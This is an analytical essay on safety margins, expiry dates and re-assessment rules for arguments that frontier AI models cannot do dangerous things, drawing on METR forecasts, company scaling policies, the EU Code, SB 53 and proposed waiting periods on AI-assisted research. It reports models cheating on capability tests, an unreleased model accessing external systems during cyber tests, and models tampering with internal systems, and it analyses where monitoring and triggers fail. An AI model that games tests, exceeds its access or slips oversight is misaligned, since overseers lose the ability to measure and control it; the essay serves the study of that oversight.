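GPT-5, which METR assessed in August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to bring either danger. It counted development as incremental if the improvement was no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, and if there was no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. METR thus set a margin in capability but gave no date until which its conclusion would hold. The argument was also circular, as METR later acknowledged, because the forecast covered future models only if they turned out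 not to be much more capable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the assessment a big step forward, but said that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would require considerable work.

In November, METR set a period of six months for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged this to be in line with the trend. It then made what it called an "aggressive extrapolation".

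METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a plausible horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years. METR extended each growth line forward, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded, which gave a ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

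METR thought most similar methods would give a ceiling below 20 hours, and argued that even 20 hours was too little for either danger. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all engineering with little supervision, because in some areas checking AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. An AI system trying to survive on its own would need to work reliably while people tried to stop it.

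The ceiling is five times the measured horizon, or 2.3 doublings, which is less than the sum above would give. At one doubling every four months, six months of growth plus the 60-day head start would raise the upper end of the interval from 350 minutes to about 23 hours. METR's growth rates were lower because they came from several years of data, including the slower years.

METR also made no separate allowance for elicitation in the ceiling. It relied on its own checks and on an unverified statement from OpenAI that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR made no allowance for different ways of scoring the test either. When it counted successful cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes and the upper end of its interval to 17.4 hours. With this scoring, the model might already have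 been above the ceiling for April. METR considered these figures far from concerning, consistent with its view that 20 hours was safe. However, they show that the ceiling was less cautious than the word "aggressive" suggests.

The forecast's one explicit exception was a significant break in the trend, which METR could not rule out. Such a break could come, for example, from a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power.

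### Whether the forecast held

For OpenAI's models, the forecast held under METR's standard scoring, which counts cheating attempts as failures. In June 2026, two months after the date of the ceiling, METR (2026) measured 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol on this scoring. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold, and the other scoring methods put it far above the ceiling, so this result only weakly supports the forecast.

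Anthropic's models came close to the ceiling and then exceeded it. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March. These results show that a developer could pass a ceiling drawn from several years of data in about four months. They don't refute the forecast, which was about OpenAI, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

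The exception for breaks in trend makes the forecast hard to judge. METR later dated Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, a month before it published the forecast, so the pace had already changed at one leading company when METR was extrapolating from the old pace at another. Someone who had used the same method for Anthropic could have blamed the miss on a break in trend and still called the forecast correct. The exception doesn't help a safety argument, because a sudden speed-up would make the argument fail early. A developer can allow for a speed-up by setting the margin with an acceleration factor above 1, even before it has evidence of acceleration.

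METR's second layer of margin, between the 13-hour ceiling and the 20 hours it still considered safe, was more successful. The 16-hour estimate for Mythos Preview fell within it, although the upper end of that estimate's interval was 55 hours, well above the 20-hour limit.

The margin has since run out, so METR was right to limit its conclusion to six months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, on the updated set of tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. If a working week is 40 hours, OpenAI went from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the threshold in the earlier example within about 12 months, compared with 16 at one doubling every four months. The informal uplift figure of 12 at Anthropic is weak evidence, but it is also above the tenfold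 speed-up that METR had treated as dangerous.

People who follow the field closely have made similar errors. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. A horizon of 40 hours in November would make the January forecast too low by 0.7 doublings, while the March guess now looks too high by at least 1.3. The sum treats the doubling time as known, so it doesn't allow for this kind of error. Adding 0.7 doublings would raise the required multiple from 12 to about 20.

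### Margins in company policies and the EU Code

Developers have also expressed margins in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The company aimed to design tests that would trigger stronger protections while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the real threshold. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, Anthropic could continue training while it ran them.

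After a fourfold increase in effective compute, a factor of 1.5 remains for testing and response. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 takes about two more months. If the pace doubles, these times fall to just under four months and about one month.

This method has the advantage that tests automatically come sooner when progress speeds up. The developer only has to track its effective compute, even if it doesn't notice the acceleration. But a six-week test that fits into two months won't fit into one, so the buffer would have to grow unless testing also became faster. The interval and the testing time also use up the whole sixfold buffer, leaving no room for measurement error. And effective compute predicts a dangerous ability only roughly, because two models with the same total can have been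 trained in different skills.

Google DeepMind has used early-warning tests, which set an alert threshold below the critical level. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections.

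A fixed alert threshold makes the margin easy to apply, because the developer only has to compare a score with a lower limit. It also allows a response to an alert that takes little effort. But it relies on an unstated assumption about the pace of progress. A threshold two doublings below the critical level gives eight months' warning when the horizon doubles every four months, but only four months' warning when it doubles every two. If the pace increased, the developer would have to lower the threshold or test more often, and it would need to know about the change before doing either.

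The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers more sources of error but gives no numbers. Companies that sign it define levels of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

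These requirements cover most of the terms in the sum. The past accuracy of assessments is a useful addition, because developers would have to examine cases such as the forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The Code does not list response time as part of the margin, but it requires companies to act when they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. They must also estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest level any of them has reached so far.

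The developer reports the details of its margin to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it uses the model to develop other models. An official could use this information to ask whether the margin allows for AI-assisted research. But the European Commission leaves the size of the margin to the developer, as long as it is "appropriate", so one company could follow the Code with a margin of one doubling and another with a margin of five. Publishing the four allowances separately would make such differences visible.

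### The cost of acting early

One objection to wide margins is that developers pay for security, monitoring and restrictions long before a model is dangerous, and users lose access to a model that would have done them no harm. Recent evidence strengthens this objection, because models do much worse in practical work than their benchmark results suggest.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none of the models met the standard it expects of employees.

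A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at one doubling every four months. If a danger depends on practical work, a developer that sets the threshold in benchmark hours without correcting for this factor would act 20 months too early, even with no margin. Adding a margin of 3.6 doublings would delay use of the model further.

The better remedy is to correct the threshold. A developer that knows about the gap can set the threshold 33 times higher in benchmark hours, or measure performance in practical work directly. It still needs a margin below the corrected threshold, because the model will improve and the tests will contain errors. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. It might also shrink within months, for instance when better scaffolding lets models use abilities they already have, so the correction should be smaller than the measured gap.

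Some dangerous tasks are also more like benchmarks than office work. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see at once whether an attempt worked and can easily try again. The difference between benchmarks and practical work at OpenAI or Google may not apply to such tasks.

A developer with a larger margin may act later if progress is faster. In the example, a developer with the 12-fold margin stops relying on the argument 14 months before it expects to reach the threshold, since 12-fold growth takes 3.6 doublings at four months each. With the 49-fold margin and the faster pace, it stops 11 months before. In both cases, eight of those months cover the time until the next assessment and the response. The rest, about six months at the slower pace and three at the faster one, allows for errors in measurement and elicitation.

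A developer does not have to withdraw a model that falls within the margin. AISI expects developers of more capable systems to add other arguments, for example that safeguards prevent misuse, and to keep using inability claims as part of them. Much of the early work would then be preparation that the developer will need anyway, such as stronger security. The objection is harder to answer when the only adequate protection is to withhold the model, because every month of unnecessary caution then deprives users of it.

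At current levels of ability, however, the required margin makes the argument hard to use. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the threshold would have to be about 480 hours (twelve working weeks) at the slower pace and about 1,900 hours (roughly a working year) at the faster one. Cotra questions whether tasks of that length are harder in the same way. A year-long project usually consists of many shorter tasks, and a team of agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might do much of it by dividing up the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on long projects rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down, but that it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. If a dangerous project could be divided up in this way, a model with an 80-hour horizon might have almost no margin, even though it would appear to be more than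 four doublings below a threshold of 1,900 hours.

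## Expiry dates and rules for re-assessment

Even a wide margin protects people only if the developer retests its models before progress uses up the margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company safety policies typically call for tests during training, before release and after release. The trigger for a new assessment can be a calendar date, a rise in effective compute, a measured gain in capability, a change in how people use the model, or an incident. Some of these triggers make tests more frequent when progress speeds up, while others allow more progress between tests.

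### Dates and computing power

A fixed expiry date is the easiest rule to check, because nobody has to measure anything and outsiders can see when a developer is late. But the interval stays the same however fast AI development moves. At an acceleration factor of 2, a six-month rule allows twice as much progress before re-assessment as it would without acceleration.

Shortening the period between tests can leave teams less time to improve them. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company changed this to six. Anthropic explains in the change log of its current policy that the shorter period had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

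A rule based on effective compute adjusts to the pace by itself. Suppose that effective compute normally grows by a factor G each year and that the developer must test again after growth by a factor k. At an acceleration factor of a, the time between assessments in months is

interval = 12 × ln k / (a × ln G)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.2 months at the old pace. The table compares several rules at this growth rate. OpenAI's original framework required tests after every twofold rise, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Anthropic set its threshold at a fourfold rise, and Google DeepMind has aimed to test after every sixfold rise.

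| Rule | Old pace | Twice the pace | Four times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test after a twofold rise | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months | Every 0.9 months |
| Test after a fourfold rise | Every 7.2 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
| Test after a sixfold rise | Every 9.3 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.3 months |
| Test every three months | 1.8-fold growth between tests | 3.2-fold growth | 10-fold growth |
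| Test every six months | 3.2-fold growth between tests | 10-fold growth | 100-fold growth |

Re-assessing a model after smaller increases in compute is more likely to catch a sudden change. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* points out that an important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute. It argues that a model's risks could therefore change within a threefold rise, which re-assessment at every fourfold rise might miss.

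Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, required a full assessment if effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the six-month limit comes first, unless the acceleration factor exceeds 1.2, in which case the compute threshold does.

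The time limit in this rule was a weak point. Anthropic could not measure improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, so it counted calendar months instead. At an acceleration factor of 2, its staff could make a year's worth of such improvements before the limit applied. The company also planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, so the time limit would have covered most progress from later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts.

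Any compute rule fails when testing takes longer than the interval between assessments. Anthropic wanted to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. The fourfold interval shrinks to a month at an acceleration factor of 7.2, which is far above current estimates. But METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and the interval shrinks to that length at a factor of about 2.9. Above that factor, the developer has to start each assessment before finishing the last one, and by the time the results arrive, its newest models are already a full fourfold step ahead of the model tested.

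Version 2.2 let training continue during the tests. At four times the old pace, effective compute more than doubles in a month, so the company would be over halfway to the next assessment when it finished the current one. If training waited for the tests, each fourfold rise in effective compute would take 2.8 months rather than 1.8, and the pace would fall from 4 times to about 2.6 times the old one. Version 2.2 allowed a milder restriction when a model was just below a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise until stronger protections were ready.

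### Capability, use and incidents

A rule can also depend directly on capability. Version 2.2 had a checkpoint for automated research, which a model reached when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic considered models below the checkpoint to be well short of its thresholds for automated research. Once a model passed the checkpoint, the company had to start testing for those thresholds.

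Like a fixed alert threshold, such a checkpoint gives less warning when progress is faster. It also works only once, and METR's time-horizon estimates for leading models passed eight hours in early 2026.

A developer could instead repeat the assessment after each gain of a set size, but measurement error makes this difficult. Suppose the rule requires a new assessment when a model scores 5 points higher on a capability index than the last model assessed, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The rule would trigger an assessment about one time in eight for a model with no real improvement, and would miss half of the models that were really 5 points better. To catch nine out of ten such models, the developer would have to assess new models even when they scored no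 higher than the last one assessed.

A change in how a model is used can matter even if the model stays the same. The most important case for acceleration is internal deployment, when a company's own researchers start to work with a model before the public can. Internal deployment is a leading indicator, but it has no clear start date because staff usually hand over their work gradually. Anthropic's current policy requires its risk reports to cover at least any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. METR's objection to the February risk report implies that AI could greatly speed up research well before it is used in that way.

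A single incident can refute an inability argument. If a model breaks into a system that its developer said it could not break into, nobody needs to estimate a margin to know that the argument is wrong. An incident can also reveal a danger that the tests left out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

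A month later, OpenAI slowed its training as well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that the coming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. According to OpenAI's announcement, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence.

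Both pauses show that a company can act on an incident within weeks, however fast AI is progressing. But an incident gives no warning before the first failure, and a company can respond only if somebody notices it. Without a rule that incidents trigger re-assessment, the formal assessment may also wait for the next scheduled date. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". It made the change in its scheduled August report, partly because of attacks by its models during internal tests. It had disclosed those attacks in June.

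### From version 2.2 to risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the fourfold rule with risk reports every three to six months. The reports cover all of the company's public models, and internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. Version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as current on December 2, 2026, keeps the schedule but lets each report describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication.

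Anthropic published the August report on the last day allowed, 30 days after the cut-off date of July 15. The next one is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The company says the extra time makes it easier to write thorough reports that stay applicable for several months. But just before a new report comes out, the information in the previous one can be seven months old.

Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two situations. The first is when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has analysed, and it then has 30 days to publish.

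How far these rules adapt to faster progress depends on Anthropic's judgement, because the policy gives no number for "significantly". The 30 days start when the company makes its determination, which may be long after staff began to use the model. An incident alone does not require an early analysis. Neither does an unreleased model that is much better at helping to make biological weapons, although version 3.0 had counted that kind of risk too.

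The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do in response. Meanwhile, staff can keep using an internal model, and the next report must explain whether deploying it was reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment, but the policy does not require staff to wait for a published analysis.

An outside reviewer must examine a report from Anthropic if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met this threshold, but it based that decision on future models, so it's unclear whether any model in the next report will count as crossing it.

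### OpenAI's guidelines and the two legal regimes

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The requirement would cover models still in development, when an inability argument about the previous model is least reliable.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the training team has made its safety case, another employee looks for gaps in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants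 a plan for pausing all affected runs as soon as someone finds a problem that may invalidate the safety case.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for a weak argument to pass. If three reviewers each had a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and their judgements were independent, at least one of them would stop the run 94% of the time. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 5% of sound cases, the company would stop about 14% of them. In practice, the judgements are not independent, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company.

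If faster development means more training runs, the number of safety cases rises automatically. A single long run is harder to cover because the model may become much stronger after the leaders have approved it. They would need to renew their approval during the run, more often if the model is improving faster. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September and expected to revise them, so they are weaker than a published commitment.

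The EU Code of Practice combines a date with other triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI applies it. At least every six months, the company considers whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities, or if connecting the model to other systems increases the risk. The Code also requires developers to list foreseeable conditions for failure, which could serve as further triggers.

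California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, find the contents of Anthropic's risk reports broadly consistent with what companies must provide under SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both regimes, includes internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

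The table shows how much progress can occur between two regular reports. The margin in the earlier example was 3.9 doublings of the time horizon.

| Rule | Longest regular gap | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (standard schedule) | 3 months | 0.8 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
| EU Code | 6 months | 1.5 doublings | 3 doublings |
| Anthropic version 3.4, including the 30 days | 7 months | 1.8 doublings | 3.5 doublings |

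At the faster pace, progress between two of Anthropic's reports could use up nearly the whole margin, even without allowing for measurement error or the time needed to respond. The triggers for early re-assessment in the policy and in the EU Code therefore matter more than the regular dates, but they depend on the developer noticing a change and judging it important.

### Dynamic safety cases

The conditions that an AI model's safety case assumes can change every week. In a dynamic safety case, the developer links each claim that may become false to a live indicator (a measurement it collects continuously) and sets a limit for that indicator. When an indicator passes its limit, software marks the claim and every conclusion that depends on it as doubtful, and a named person has to respond by a deadline.

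For the inability argument in the earlier example, a developer could use these indicators:

| Claim | Live indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| No model in use has a time horizon above 3.3 hours | Short automated test of every new checkpoint | Estimate above 3 hours |
| The horizon doubles every four months at most | Algorithmic efficiency in the company's experiments | Growth faster than in the baseline period |
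| Better tools add at most half a doubling | Results of the best public scaffolds | Horizon 40% longer than in the developer's test |
| No team uses the model for unsupervised research | Access records and the share of work without human approval | First large unsupervised project |

The developer can also recalculate the expiry date whenever an indicator changes. In the example, the argument lasts 16 months at one doubling every four months. After six months, the remaining margin is 2.4 doublings, which would last nearly ten more months at that pace. If the developer then estimates an acceleration factor of 1.5 from algorithmic efficiency, the remaining period shrinks to just over six months. With a fixed date, the developer might not learn this until the next assessment.

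Companies already use parts of this approach for safeguards. For models that needed stronger protections, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk. At OpenAI, a live alert triggers an automatic pause. An inability argument is harder to monitor, because the developer has to detect that a model has gained an ability, possibly before anyone has used it.

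The most important claims may have no good indicator. For example, no measurement can show that the developer has thought of every way to misuse a model. Capability indices lag behind changes in capability, and saturated tests no longer register them. Staff who know which scores decide whether they can continue may also start to improve those scores instead of the safety that the scores represent.

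False alarms are another practical problem. If a developer checks 20 indicators every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about ten a year. Staff who have to pause work each time will want looser limits. A sensible compromise is to let one doubtful indicator start a quick investigation, and to restrict the model only if several indicators agree or the investigation confirms the problem.

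OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the complexity of new levels of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Live indicators face the same difficulty, since a developer chooses them before it knows what the next model will be able to do. A dynamic safety case can shorten the delay between a change and a new assessment, but it still needs a final expiry date in case every indicator misses the change.

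### What happens when an argument expires

An expiry date has little effect unless something happens when it passes. The developer could stop using the model, restrict it, or keep using it while preparing a new argument.

Version 2.2 came closest to a clear default. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it, which meant adding stronger protections and checking whether the model needed even more. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model in one field. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause the training of equally or more capable models until its security was strong enough. However, version 2.2 set no consequence for an assessment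 that was merely late.

The current policy has no such default. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. A company can still choose to wait. Anthropic did so in November, when it delayed a new model by six weeks with the option to extend the delay, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

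SB 53 requires reports but does not make a developer stop using a model whose assessment is out of date. Under the EU Code, the developer must decide whether the risk is still acceptable. One company framework that uses the Code's terms (hosted by METR, 2025) allows development, release or use only when the risk "is deemed acceptable". OpenAI's guidelines come closest to making stopping the default, but they apply to training runs.

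Williams and Freund give a reason to be wary of strict defaults. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a threshold could bring very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. They think the new policy makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would pause. An exception in the old policy also let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

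Their argument also applies to expiry dates. If expiry forces an immediate stop, the developer has a strong reason to test on time, but also to choose long validity periods and easy tests. If expiry changes nothing, the developer can extend any argument by testing late. An automatic restriction is a better default for a model already in use, because the model does not suddenly become more dangerous and the developer controls several of the ways it could gain ability. Until the new assessment is complete, the developer can hold off on adding tools, raising token budgets, connecting the model to stronger models or training it further.

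Such a restriction can't last indefinitely, because customers will keep improving their own prompts and scaffolds. The developer should therefore set a deadline for withdrawing the model, and measure the grace period until then in progress as well as months. A one-month grace period uses up a quarter of a doubling if the doubling time is four months, and half a doubling if it is two. The margin has to include this progress from the start.

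The default should be stricter for an untested successor, which the developer should keep out of use until it has its own argument. The old argument never covered this model, so there is no earlier conclusion to extend, and restricting its tools or budget would not show that it is weak enough to be safe. The default should also rule out internal research use, because the model could speed up work on the one after it.

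## Slowing the loop: waiting periods and capability limits

Waiting periods and capability limits change the pace of progress, while margins and re-assessment rules fit a developer's argument to that pace. In the formula T = M / (a r), a wider margin raises M, while keeping the newest models out of research lowers the acceleration factor, a. A waiting period also lets evaluators finish testing a model before anyone uses it to build the next one. Without such a rule, staff can rely on a model for weeks before the company publishes an analysis of its risks, as Anthropic's staff did with Model 2.

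### Sixty days, or fourteen

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period for the whole industry in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to steer safely. One of the essay's five principles for legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation.

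Lifland (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere within a wide range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human understanding the process.

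Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He optimistically assumes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

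Fourteen days is also short compared with the time testing takes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU Code of Practice, under which at least 20 business days (four weeks) are appropriate for most systemic risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. In the earlier example, a 14-day wait would cover only the tests, a 60-day wait would cover the review as well, and a 90-day wait would also cover the work on new protections.

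### The details of a waiting rule

A legal rule has to specify the day the waiting period begins. This is difficult because a developer saves many checkpoints of a model and can start using one before training ends. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests counting from the day the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can later confirm which checkpoint the developer is using without holding a copy of it.

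The company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until X days have passed. annawang would start with X at 10 and perhaps raise it to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents.

A ban on every internal use except testing blocks more than Amodei's rule, which covers only research that improves future models. Under Amodei's rule, staff could use a new model at once to write software for customers. But the same tools often serve both products and research, and an auditor would struggle to tell whether a given piece of work made later models more capable. The broader ban is much easier to check.

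The developer may continue to train the checkpoint while it waits. annawang considered blocking this too, but decided that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and would still find better algorithms during the wait that they could apply all at once afterwards. But further training produces new weights, which have a new hash and need their own wait. Under this rule, AISI's results for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not have shortened the wait for the newer, stronger one.

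A whole model family becomes subject to the rule as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt as harmless, and a developer that wrongly claims the exemption faces a penalty. Suppose that "substantially" means 5 points on a capability index and that each new model gains 3. If the developer compared each model only with the one before, none would ever have to wait, but the second new model is 6 points ahead of the last one that completed a wait. The rule still depends on measurement, and in the earlier example the error in comparing two scores is close to 5 points.

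In an emergency, the auditor could allow the developer to use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, the developer might have just trained a corrected model that could counter one already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a much longer lag. In the version annawang quotes, only AI systems trained at least nine months ago may conduct or assist with AI research. If companies had adopted this rule in early December 2026, their researchers would have had to return to models trained by early March, about when METR tested the first version of Mythos Preview. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 index points a year, they would have lost about 22 points of capability.

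Another variant, proposed in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one. That is about two months of progress, so the rule would at first resemble a 60-day wait. But a company could shorten the lag by releasing its models sooner, perhaps before it had tested them properly.

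A rule that delayed only public release would let the loop continue. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless developers also delay development and internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules in 2025 focused mainly on systems for external users and were unclear enough in scope that internal systems could escape them.

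### How much time a wait buys

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated both versions of the wait in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but both delays are much shorter than that.

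Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports similar figures. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

The effect is small because research continues during the wait. Researchers use the best model that has already finished its waiting period, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one. The table shows how far behind it would be, in doublings of the time horizon.

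| Minimum age of models used for research | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.1 doublings | 0.2 doublings |
| 60 days | 0.5 doublings | 1.0 doubling |
| 90 days | 0.7 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
| 9 months | 2.3 doublings | 4.5 doublings |

The delay is nonetheless longer than the wait itself, because slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. A simplified formula shows the size of this effect. If researchers always work with a model that is w days old, and w is short, the delay in reaching a given level of capability is roughly

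delay = w × ln(a₂ / a₁)

where a₁ is the acceleration factor now and a₂ is the factor when models reach that level. If the factor rises from 2 to 20 on the way, the logarithm is 2.3. A 60-day wait then causes a delay of 138 days and a 14-day wait a delay of 32, close to Gould and Bostock's results.

If the factor stayed at 2, neither wait would cause a delay, since a slightly older model would help just as much as the newest one. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI assistance is growing fastest, which fits Amodei's description of it as "a control rod". But the delay grows only logarithmically as the factor rises. Even if the factor rose a hundredfold, a 60-day wait would delay progress by about nine months.

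The formula overstates the effect of long waits. In a step-by-step calculation where the tenfold rise would otherwise take a year, a nine-month lag delays it by about ten months. The delay would be longer if researchers also had to give up models they already use.

For the simulations, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and calls this generous. If the rule covered only models with significantly greater capabilities, developers could use smaller upgrades immediately. The simulated results are medians of wide distributions. The underlying model also takes growth in compute as given, so companies keep adding chips at the planned rate however the rule affects their research.

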